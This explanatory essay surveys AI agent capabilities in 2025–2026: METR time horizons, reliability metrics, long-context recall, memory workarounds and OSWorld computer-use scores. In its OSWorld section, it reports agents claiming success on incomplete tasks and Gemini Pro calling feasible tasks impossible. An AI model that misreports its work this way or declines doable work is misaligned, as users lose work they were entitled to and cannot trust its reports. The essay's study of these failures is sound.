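Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of about five hours. If its curve was as steep as GPT-5's, it would succeed on about 97% of five-minute tasks and 28% of 16-hour ones. That assumption is reasonable, because Nguyen and Fithian found that using a single steepness for all models predicts results on unseen tasks better than using a separate one for each. The horizon is less certain. METR's confidence interval ran from just under 3 hours to about 12, which puts success on a 16-hour task between 20% and 44%.

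### What a two-hour horizon means

A two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, measured by the time a person needs to do it. People often misread it as the time an agent can work before it breaks down. An agent that succeeds usually finishes in much less than two hours, and an agent can also run all night without achieving anything.

A model with a two-hour horizon can't do every two-hour job either. METR's tasks are unusually tidy, with complete instructions and a clear definition of success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance fell substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

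The 50% success rate at a model's horizon is an average across tasks, and its chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. Near its horizon, GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of tasks, and the rest were split evenly between tasks it always completed and tasks it always failed. If it had even odds on the mixed tasks, one success at a task of this length would raise its chance of succeeding at the same task again from one in two to five in six. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 models. All of a model's runs at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent and followed the curve.

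This makes a trial run valuable to users. A company that wants an agent to prepare the same kind of report every week can find out fairly quickly whether the agent can do it, but learns much less about whether the agent can do a new kind of task.

### From one hour to five in 2025

The 50% horizon of the leading models grew about fivefold between February and November 2025. In January 2026, METR published estimates from both its original set of 170 tasks and the revised set of 228:

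| Model | Released in 2025 | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | May | 86 minutes | 101 minutes |
| Grok 4 | July | 109 minutes | not estimated |
| GPT-5 | August | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September | 122 minutes | not estimated |
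| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November | 173 minutes | not estimated |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

The revised figures are approximate, since METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting two months later. The estimate of GPT-5's horizon also rose by 55% when METR changed the tasks. A small gap between two models in the table is therefore weak evidence of which is better.

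The growth rate also depends on the tasks and the starting date. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every 196 days. Among models released since the start of 2024, it doubled every 109 days on the original tasks and every 89 days on the revised ones.

Some observers had expected even faster progress. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024. He had thought there were reasonable arguments that horizons might already have reached eight hours, because developers were putting so much more computing power into reinforcement learning, but no such jump had occurred.

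By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks difficult enough to test the models. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR can find a model's limit only if the model fails some tasks and solves others, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy" (quoted in Understanding AI). Most of the tasks behind the original estimates had taken people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that METR needed much longer ones.

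### Problems with the scale

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by letting the data determine the relationship. They found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, while outside that range difficulty rises with length roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

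This mainly affects models from before 2025, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The growth from one hour to five happened outside the flat range, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. However, GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes is within the flat range, where a small change in the success rate can move the 80% horizon by many minutes. The gap between the 94% success rate calculated above for five-minute tasks and the 80% for 25-minute tasks is probably also too large.

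Their own curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's method on all twelve scores they used. They also estimated each model's general ability at software tasks, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how fast models improved at software, even if a horizon of "five hours" is not quite accurate for a particular model.

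The human times are uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with this uncertainty included. METR normally ignores the attempts in which people failed, so a task that most people fail can look shorter than it is. Accounting for those attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's timings were systematically off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

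### From even odds to near certainty

Few employers would accept work that is wrong half the time, so higher success rates matter too. METR reports that the 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate to the 50% horizon, and it expects the same for horizons above 80%. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. For example, if the scorer rejects correct answers on one task in fifty, even a perfect agent scores only 98%.

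The curve gives a rough estimate of the 99% horizon METR would find for GPT-5, about 30 seconds. The flat range makes this figure very uncertain, but the 99% horizon is clearly a tiny fraction of the headline number.

The same curve shows how long users might wait for dependable results. To raise the success rate on a given task from 50% to 80%, a model's horizon has to grow 5.5-fold, or about two and a half doublings. On its revised tasks, METR measured a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. At those rates, going from 50% to 80% would take 7 to 11 months, and going from 50% to 99%, which requires eight doublings, would take two to three years. A model can therefore look impressive on a kind of task long before anyone can rely on it to do that task unsupervised.

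### How errors compound

Long tasks are difficult partly because they have more places to go wrong. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is 0.99^n, which falls to one half after about 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, it falls to one half after about 693 steps, so removing nine-tenths of the errors lets the agent complete tasks ten times as long half the time.

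Real agents don't closely fit a model in which the risk of failure is constant for each minute of human work. If GPT-5 did, its 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes and a success rate below 1% on 16-hour tasks. METR's curve gives 25 minutes and 17%. GPT-5 therefore fails more often on fairly short tasks than it would under a constant risk, and less often on very long ones. This makes sense if success depends on the type of task as well as its length. Some short tasks need a skill the model lacks, and some long ones consist of work it does well.

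Agents can also do better than the simple chain by repairing their mistakes. When a program crashes, for example, the agent can use the error message to try again. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and it again has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps.

Repair works less well when an agent tends to repeat its mistakes while checking its work. For example, an agent that mistakes prices in euros for prices in dollars may make the same assumption when it checks, and so miss the error. If such blind spots cause the agent to catch only half of its errors, the 693 steps fall to 138. During a long task, an agent may also forget an early decision and later contradict it.

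Correlation can also help, though. Suppose an agent makes errors on 10% of the steps in one task out of ten, and none in the other nine. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes 90% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if the errors were spread evenly.

### Twelve measures of reliability

An average success rate does not show whether an agent fails at random, fails on the same tasks every time, or does damage when it fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) uses ideas from aviation and nuclear safety to measure these properties separately. The Princeton team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

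Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works in airline customer service, changing bookings and issuing refunds. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so they used the other 26. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and gave the agent's tools a 20% chance of failing.

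| Group | The measures | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same result, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and use similar resources | Results varied between runs for all models, with little improvement over time |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Faults and new formats did little harm, but rewording hurt many models |
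| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two | Confidence matched success rates better in newer models, but on GAIA it was no better at singling out the failures |
| Safety | How often the agent broke a rule, and how serious the violations were | The newest models broke far fewer rules, and serious violations were rare |

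Most models coped well with the broken tools, which supports the idea that agents can recover from errors. But a tool timeout is easier to notice than a mistaken assumption about currency. The models had more trouble when a customer asked for the same thing in different words. The most common violation in customer service was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Rabanser and colleagues also combined their measures into an overall reliability score. Accuracy rose quickly over the 24 months, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

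That comparison depends on how they built the score. Outcome consistency, probably the closest to what most people mean by reliability, makes up only a ninth of it. The score for each task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded:

| Successful runs out of five | Consistency score |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1.00 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

An agent that always fails a task gets a perfect score for consistency. A better model that solves the task in four runs out of five scores only 0.36, although any user would prefer it. Some of the slow progress may therefore come from models beginning to solve tasks that their predecessors never could. This may also help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

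Several other choices make progress look slower. Most models handled tool faults and changed formats so well that they had little room to improve, and those two measures make up two-ninths of the overall score. Another two-ninths depends on whether the agent takes similar actions and uses similar resources each time, which matters more to an auditor than to a customer who just wants the right refund. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score so that a good average can't hide a rare disaster, but safety is one of the areas that improved most.

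The test settings may have favoured older models too. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in models' answers where they could, but reasoning models do not offer that setting, so they ran with their defaults. Many of the newer models are reasoning models, so some of their inconsistency may come from randomness that the older ones did not have.

One scoring choice works in the opposite direction, because the predictability measure in the overall score rises with accuracy once an agent succeeds more than half the time. An agent that states its average success rate as its confidence on every task gets 0.75 on this measure if it is right half the time and 0.91 if it is right 90% of the time. More accurate models thus gained some of their reliability score automatically, yet the overall score still rose only slowly.

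The exact gap between accuracy and reliability therefore means little, but the results of the repeated runs don't depend on how the measures are combined. In these runs, leading models often failed tasks they had solved on another attempt, even in 2026. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if its output takes effect immediately.

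### Judgement on open-ended work

METR's 2025 tasks all had automatic scorers, which made them similar to the exercises developers use for reinforcement learning, so progress on them may overstate progress elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several measures of AI ability had sped up since reasoning models arrived in 2024, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

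In November 2026, METR extended its tests to such work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) evaluated public models on skills that matter for AI research. Some of the new tasks take people far longer than the original ones, and others are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

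In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The second result is easier to interpret because it has a human baseline. METR's researchers, who are professional evaluation designers, might also reject most proposals from capable people outside the field. Still, if models had good judgement about research, at least a few of their designs should have been useful.

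Slow or unclear feedback is a plausible cause of this weakness. A program passes or fails its tests within seconds, but a choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong, and people may never agree on the quality of a philosophical argument. Reinforcement learning has much less feedback to train on in those cases. The weakness matters for AI research because a research project needs someone to choose good questions as well as write code. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined AI research separately.

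Data from inside AI companies also suggests that benchmark horizons exceed what agents can do in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google found in their own work with estimates for equally capable models on METR's scale. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. But they were extrapolated from an index of other benchmarks, not measured by METR, so some of the gap may come from the extrapolation. Some may also come from unclear goals and missing information, which agents face in ordinary work but not in METR's original tasks.

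## Memory within and between sessions

An AI agent starts each assignment without the knowledge an employee gains from a year in a job, such as which clients pay late and why last spring's plan failed, unless someone supplies it. This probably explains part of why agents do better on METR's self-contained tasks than on ordinary work.

A deployed model can hold information in its weights and in its context window. The weights are billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that store what the model has learned about subjects such as languages, chemistry or programming. Developers fix the weights before release, so all users share the same ones and conversations don't change them. The context window holds the conversation so far, along with any files and instructions. The next session starts with an empty window, so the model no longer has anything a user explained only in conversation.

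Some context windows were very large by 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 accepted up to a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. But models were often much worse at using long texts than short ones.

### From one planted sentence to eight similar requests

In "needle in a haystack", the best-known test of long inputs, a model must answer a question about one sentence hidden in a long document. *Context Rot* (2025), a study by Chroma, a company that works on search for AI applications, reports that leading models get near-perfect scores. However, the question usually repeats words from the hidden sentence, so a model can find the answer by matching words.

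A harder benchmark, NoLiMa, removes the overlap. In one example, the text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. To answer, the model has to connect the museum with Helsinki. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts but 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. The drop clearly came from the extra text rather than missing facts, since GPT-4o answered almost everything correctly in short texts. Ten of the twelve models in the original test lost more than half of their short-text score at 32,000 tokens, although all twelve had advertised windows of at least 128,000.

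MRCR, short for multi-round co-reference resolution, tests whether a model can tell similar items apart. The model reads a long artificial conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, among many similar ones. It then has to reproduce one particular reply. In an example from LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, the model has to return the second poem about tapirs. The score measures how closely the model's text matches the right reply.

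OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives results for two models from late 2025 when the conversation contained eight identical requests:

| Length of input, in tokens | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 65.3% | 98.2% |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 44.0% | 95.3% |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 36.0% | 85.6% |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 29.6% | 77.0% |

Scores depend on the number of identical requests as well as the length. With four requests instead of eight, GPT-5.2 scored close to 100% even at 256,000 tokens.

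Google published its own eight-request results with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reproduces them. The first column is an average for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens:

| Model | Up to 128,000 tokens | At 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.0% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.6% | not supported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.0% | 16.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | not supported |

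At a million tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro did little better than a model would if it found all eight replies and picked one at random. Such a model would be right 12.5% of the time and would get some credit for accidental similarities.

Results from the two companies are hard to compare. Google reported 61.6% for GPT-5.1, higher than the 46% average of OpenAI's own figures over the same range. For GPT-5.2, Google later reported 83.8%, lower than OpenAI's average of 92%. These differences are much smaller than the drop in scores from short to long inputs.

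Scores do not fall this much on every long task. On BrowseComp Long Context, a test based on web research questions, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1 scored 90.0% at 128,000 tokens and 89.5% at 256,000. The same model could therefore be reliable at finding a fact in a large set of documents but not at identifying the fifth of eight similar drafts.

### Longer inputs with the same difficulty

A longer MRCR conversation contains more similar requests, so it may be harder for reasons other than length. Chroma tried to isolate the effect of length by testing 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions about a single planted sentence. It kept the question and sentence the same and changed only the amount of surrounding text. The models got worse as the input grew, and did so faster when the question and the sentence were less alike in meaning.

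Even one distractor, a sentence that resembled the answer but was wrong, lowered scores further, and four lowered them more. One question, for example, asked for the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate. The answer was to write every week, but the researchers also planted a sentence saying that a college professor had recommended writing every day. Claude models tended to reply that they could not find the answer, whereas GPT models more often gave a wrong answer confidently. A user can search again if told that the answer wasn't found, but may never notice a wrong one.

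In another of Chroma's tests, models had to copy out a single word repeated up to 10,000 times, with one different word somewhere in the sequence. A few lines of code could do this perfectly. The models became less accurate as the sequence grew, and starting at about 500 to 750 words, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produced text that was not in the original. This test is less informative about normal use because Chroma turned the models' reasoning off or down to its minimum.

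Chroma has a commercial interest in persuading people to search for relevant text instead of filling the context window. But it published its code, and the results on NoLiMa and MRCR are consistent with its findings.

### Why extra text causes errors

One proposed cause is that a model's attention gets diluted. To produce each new token, the model compares the current point in the text with every earlier token and gives each one a relevance score. It converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%, and combines information from the tokens in those proportions. If one token scores s points above n others that all score the same, its share is:

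share = e^s / (e^s + n)

The relevant token gets about 96% of the attention among 1,000 others if it has a 10-point lead, but only 18% among 100,000. With a 15-point lead, it still gets 97% among 100,000. A word that appears in both the question and the text can produce a large lead, which would explain why models can still match words in long texts where they miss subtler connections. Distractors would add to the problem because they also score highly.

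Real models make many such comparisons in many layers, so the formula is only a rough guide. It also cannot explain why all 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, which left its length unchanged. Chroma suggests that a text's structure affects how attention works, but has not shown how.

Another possible cause is the way models represent the position of each word. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) describes an adjustment to this that raised the NoLiMa score of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. The model still lost about half its score between the two lengths, as it had before the adjustment, so in this model, at least, better handling of position did little to stop the decline.

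Researchers also disagree about whether models fail to find the right passage or fail to use it. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), which includes tests on texts of up to a million characters, supports the first explanation. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that longer texts lower performance even when a model has found everything it needs. Both problems may exist, in which case better search would remove only some of the errors.

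### Recall between sessions

LongMemEval tests whether a chat assistant can answer questions about a user's earlier conversations. Some questions require combining several sessions, putting events in order, or noticing that newer information has replaced older. Chroma gave models 306 of these questions, once with the whole chat history (about 113,000 tokens on average) and once with only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). All the models did much better with the shorter input. Letting them reason first improved both scores but did not close the gap.

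One question was how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the day the user planted tomato saplings. The full history contained the dates, and the correct answer was six days, but Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the dates were missing.

In this setup, the software puts all the earlier sessions into one window, so the test measures how well a model reads a long record, not whether the model has stored anything. Hendrycks and colleagues test storage more strictly, by requiring a new session with external tools switched off. In one example, the AI meets several fictional people, each with an occupation and a hobby. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, it has to say which one is the botanist. Other questions are about the ending of yesterday's draft novel or an address mentioned earlier in the day.

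GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories follows almost directly from these rules, because a model with fixed weights, an empty context window and no tools has nowhere to store an earlier conversation.

In ordinary use, the software around GPT-5 can save notes about a user and load them into later sessions. A test of the whole system would give credit for that, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard such methods as workarounds that hide the missing ability. The practical importance of that gap depends on how often the workarounds fail.

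### Search, summaries and memory files

The simplest workaround is to keep everything in the context window. An agent that writes 2,000 tokens at each step of a project fills a 200,000-token window in 100 steps. It also rereads its earlier work at every step, which adds up to 9.9 million tokens. At GPT-5.2's launch price of $1.75 per million input tokens, that reading costs about $17, or about $2 with OpenAI's discount for text the model has recently processed. A million-token window would last five times as long, or 500 steps, but the agent would read 25 times as much. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this approach to break down on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated information.

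**Searching stored notes.** In retrieval-augmented generation, software divides stored text into passages and represents the meaning of each as a list of numbers. It represents the question the same way, then puts the passages that match it most closely into the model's context window. *UNREAL* (2026) reports tests in which models given selected passages outperformed models given the full text, regardless of the number of passages.

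The search can miss a passage that uses different words from the question, and it can return passages that look relevant but are not. *UNREAL* reports that these wrong matches lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random passages, even when the right passage was present, and that the difference grew as the software retrieved more. Retrieving fewer passages limits the wrong matches but raises the risk of missing the answer. Search is also poorly suited to questions about a whole record, such as how many times a client has complained, because one missed passage makes the total wrong.

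**Summarising old context.** When the window is nearly full, the software can replace the earlier steps with a summary, a method called compaction. The difficulty is that the model has to decide what to keep before it knows what it will need. If each summary keeps a particular fact with 95% probability, the chance that the fact survives 20 summaries is:

0.95^20 ≈ 36%

If each summary takes up 20,000 tokens, the agent in the example writes its 20th after 1,810 steps. For the fact to have a 90% chance of lasting that long, each summary would need about a 99.5% chance of keeping it. If the project depends on ten such facts, the chance that all ten survive at that rate is only about 35%.

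These losses compound like errors on a long task, but the calculation assumes that each summary is an independent risk. In practice, a fact that has survived several summaries probably looks important, so it is likely to survive the next. An agent that saves the full record elsewhere can also check it, if it notices that something is missing.

**Memory files.** An agent can write notes to a file and read them at the start of its next session. Notes stay exactly as written, and a person can inspect and correct them. But the agent has to recognise what is worth writing down and later open the right file. Outdated notes remain until someone removes them, and a mistaken note can mislead every later session. As the file grows, it takes up more of the context window or requires a search, which brings back the earlier problems.

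Some knowledge is hard to put into notes. A file can record that a client wants prices in euros, but it is much less useful for skills that people in the laboratory trial needed, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy.

### Long runs that fall apart

Some failures on long tasks have causes other than a limited context window. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, models run a simple simulated vending business for a long time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that every model tested had some runs in which it fell into a loop of failures and did not recover. Results varied widely between runs, and the breakdowns were not clearly related to the limits of the context window, so a bigger window alone would probably not have prevented them. An agent can lose track of its goal, or keep acting on a mistaken belief about what has happened, even when all its records are available.

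### What improved in 2026

The best models became much better at using long context windows during 2026, though not steadily. Google DeepMind's technical summary *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (February 2026) reports that the new model scored 84.9% on the eight-request test at up to 128,000 tokens, compared with 77.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. Both models scored 26.3% at a million tokens.

OpenAI's models improved sharply at that length a few months later. A comparison by the software vendor CodingFleet lists GPT-5.5 at 74.0% on inputs between 512,000 and a million tokens, about twice GPT-5.4's 36.6%. Newer models were not always better, since the same comparison lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 76% and its successor, Opus 4.7, at only 32.2%. By September, according to figures Willison recorded, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of up to a million.

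Models still did worse on longer inputs when a task required more than finding the right item. In GraphWalks, a model traces connections through a large network described in text. According to Agentpedia, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. But longer inputs in this test also contain larger networks, which accounts for part of the drop.

Systems for carrying information forward also improved. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software. With software that preserved its reasoning between requests and summarised long histories, the same model scored 99.9%, and the cost of the run fell from $26,000 to $19,000. The comparison does not separate the effects of these two changes. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, stays focused over millions of tokens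 and produces better work when it can use its own notes.

None of these methods changes the model's weights, so learning during use remains unsolved. GPT-6 Astra's window would still fill after 500 steps of 2,000 tokens, and the agent would then depend on summaries, search or notes. The direct solution is continual learning, in which a model updates its weights from experience. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that this could use a small add-on set of weights that keeps adjusting while the main model stays fixed.

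The main technical obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what a model already knew. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a review from July 2026, found that deployed models still lacked anything like human continual learning. People usually get faster and make fewer mistakes after a year in a job. An agent can draw on a year of notes, but the skill of its underlying model stays the same until the developer trains a new one.

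## Operating a computer through its screen

If a client's system has an API, an interface that lets one program send commands to another, a model can submit an invoice with a few lines of code. But many organisations' systems, such as old expense portals, offer only buttons and forms for people. An agent that can use a screen, mouse and keyboard can work with these systems as they are. Frontier models were far behind people at this at the start of 2025, but had almost caught up on the best-known test by December.

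### From screenshot to click

The software around the model takes a screenshot and passes it to the model with the user's instruction and a record of recent steps. The model writes its next action as a short command, such as a click 300 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 540 from the top. The software carries out the command and takes a new screenshot. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or impossible, or reaches a step limit.

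Grounding means turning an intention such as "click Save" into the right point on the screen. It is partly a vision problem, and the margin for error is small. An 80-by-24-pixel button covers less than a thousandth of a 1920-by-1080 screen. Some agents use a large model to plan and a small one, trained for grounding, to find the coordinates.

### The OSWorld tasks and their human baseline

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark that most developers adopted. It has 369 tasks on computers running Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system, with programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. A typical task is to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation. About 8% of the tasks are impossible, usually because the program lacks the requested feature, and the agent has to recognise this.

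When the agent stops, a scoring program inspects the final state of the computer. It might compare a saved spreadsheet with the correct one, or check that the browser has deleted a website's cookies. The steps the agent took don't affect the score.

The human baseline of 72.36% comes from computer science students who had basic computer skills but had not used the programs before. Their median time per task was 112 seconds. They succeeded on about 85% of the tasks that took people less than a minute, but only half of those that took more than three. People who use these programs every day would probably do better.

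### Scores during 2025

The best model in April 2024 scored 12.2% on the original version of OSWorld. Figures for early 2025 are rough. AIgazine's *The Race to Human-Level Computer Use* gives about 20% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and almost 30% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's computer-use model, but doesn't distinguish the original test from its later revision.

That revision, OSWorld-Verified, came out in July 2025. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how the group behind the benchmark fixed about 300 problems, including changed websites, vague instructions and scoring programs that rejected correct answers. Such fixes can raise a score without any improvement in the model, so results from the two versions are not comparable. XLANG Lab therefore tested existing models again. The official results, which Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces, allow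 a comparison on the revised version alone:

| Date in 2025 | System | Step limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | o3 | 100 | 23.0% |
| July | OpenAI's computer-use model | 50 | 31.3% |
| July | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 | 35.8% |
| July | Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 43.9% |
| July | Agent S2.5 with o3 | 100 | 56.0% |
| August | CoACT-1 | 150 | 60.8% |
| October | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 62.9% |
| October | Agent S3 with GPT-5, ten attempts | 100 | 69.9% |
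| December | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5, one attempt | 100 | 66.0% |
| December | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, ten attempts | 100 | 72.6% |

Scores depended heavily on the scaffold. OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0% alone and 56.0% inside Agent S2.5, a scaffold made by Simular. The step limit also affected scores, and o3 alone scored only 9.1% when limited to 15 steps.

Agent S3, a successor version of Agent S, beat the human baseline by 0.24 points, which is less than a single task is worth. It made ten attempts at each task and selected one. With one attempt, it was still about six points behind the students. The trade journalist Riley Cross describes Agent S as the first system to beat the human baseline (Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*).

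### One task, several ways to fail

One OSWorld task is to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document. A person with introductory computer experience should need less than 30 seconds. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) reports that an agent took 12 minutes.

The agent has to select exactly two paragraphs and then find the spacing control, which takes several accurate clicks. Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed attempts and found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of them, often after the model had written a sound plan. Claude 3 sometimes confused column B of a spreadsheet with column C.

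If a click misses the spacing control, the next screenshot may look almost the same as the last. The agent has to notice that nothing happened and work out why. Xie and colleagues saw agents click repeatedly with small adjustments until they ran out of steps.

A stray click can also open a pop-up or another program, and then the agent's plan no longer matches the screen. Xie and colleagues tested how well agents cope with clutter, using 28 tasks that an agent completed about half the time. They moved or shrank the window, or covered the screen with irrelevant programs. The success rate fell by more than 60%, and in some cases by as much as 80%.

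Finally, the agent has to detect when the task is complete. If it changes only one paragraph and reports success, the document is still wrong. Some agents instead gave up too early. Gemini Pro, for example, tended to report that tasks were impossible when they were not.

Most of these observations are of models from 2023 and 2024. Abhyankar and colleagues later analysed GTA1, an agent that used o3, and attributed 23% of its errors to poor grounding. Because of these errors, it took up to 30 extra steps on a single task.

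The scorer for the line-spacing task could also reject a correct solution. XLANG Lab found that a solution could be correct whether or not it changed the blank line between the two paragraphs, but the scorer did not accept both versions until it was revised.

### More steps and more minutes

Abhyankar and colleagues worked out the fewest steps a person would need for every OSWorld task, then compared those minimums with the number of steps 16 agents took. Even the best agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary.

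Each step was also slow. Agent S2 took more than 40 minutes to create a user account with access to only one folder, using 50 steps of about 48 seconds each. GTA1 took almost twice as long, because at each step it generated several possible actions and had another model choose among them. Taking screenshots and moving the mouse accounted for only about 3% of Agent S2's time and 1% of GTA1's. Calls to the models took nearly all the rest. Later steps could take three times as long as early ones, because the model had to reread a growing record of what it had done.

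In 2025, agents were slower than people at using a computer through its screen, but they were usually several times faster than people on the programming tasks they completed in METR's tests.

*UI-CUBE* (2025), a November benchmark of business software, found that agents exceeded the human step count by a smaller margin but succeeded much less often on longer tasks. People needed 5.6 steps for its simple tasks and 41.4 for its complex ones. OpenAI's computer-use model completed 70.3% of the simple tasks and 10.5% of the complex ones, and Anthropic's agent completed 66.7% and 9.5%.

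### How much of OSWorld needs a screen

Epoch AI reviewed the tasks in 2025 and concluded that an agent can do many of them with little use of the screen. About 15% need only a terminal, a window for typing commands. In another 30%, the agent can replace much of the clicking with commands and short programs. For example, one task is to fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but a model can write a script that edits the file. Even some agents without a special tool for running code installed software to do this.

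A user who only wants the finished spreadsheet has no reason to object if an agent edits the file with a script instead of through the screen. But that script can't fill in a form on another organisation's website, so a high OSWorld score could exaggerate an agent's ability to deal with institutions.

A rough calculation suggests that the shortcuts explain only part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 62.9%. An agent that solved every task in Epoch AI's two groups and correctly rejected every impossible one would score at most 15% + 30% + 8% = 53%. Sonnet 4.5 must therefore have solved at least a fifth of the remaining tasks, which depend more on the screen. The true share was probably higher, since no model solves all the easy tasks.

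Epoch AI found other flaws that make small differences in scores hard to interpret. About 10% of the tasks had serious errors, and about 10% relied on live websites that could change. Many instructions were ambiguous. One asked the agent to align text boxes, and Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether it was clear which to align, the boxes or the text inside them. Ambiguous tasks partly test how well a model guesses what the user wants, which is a useful skill but a different one from operating a computer.

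### Past the human baseline in 2026

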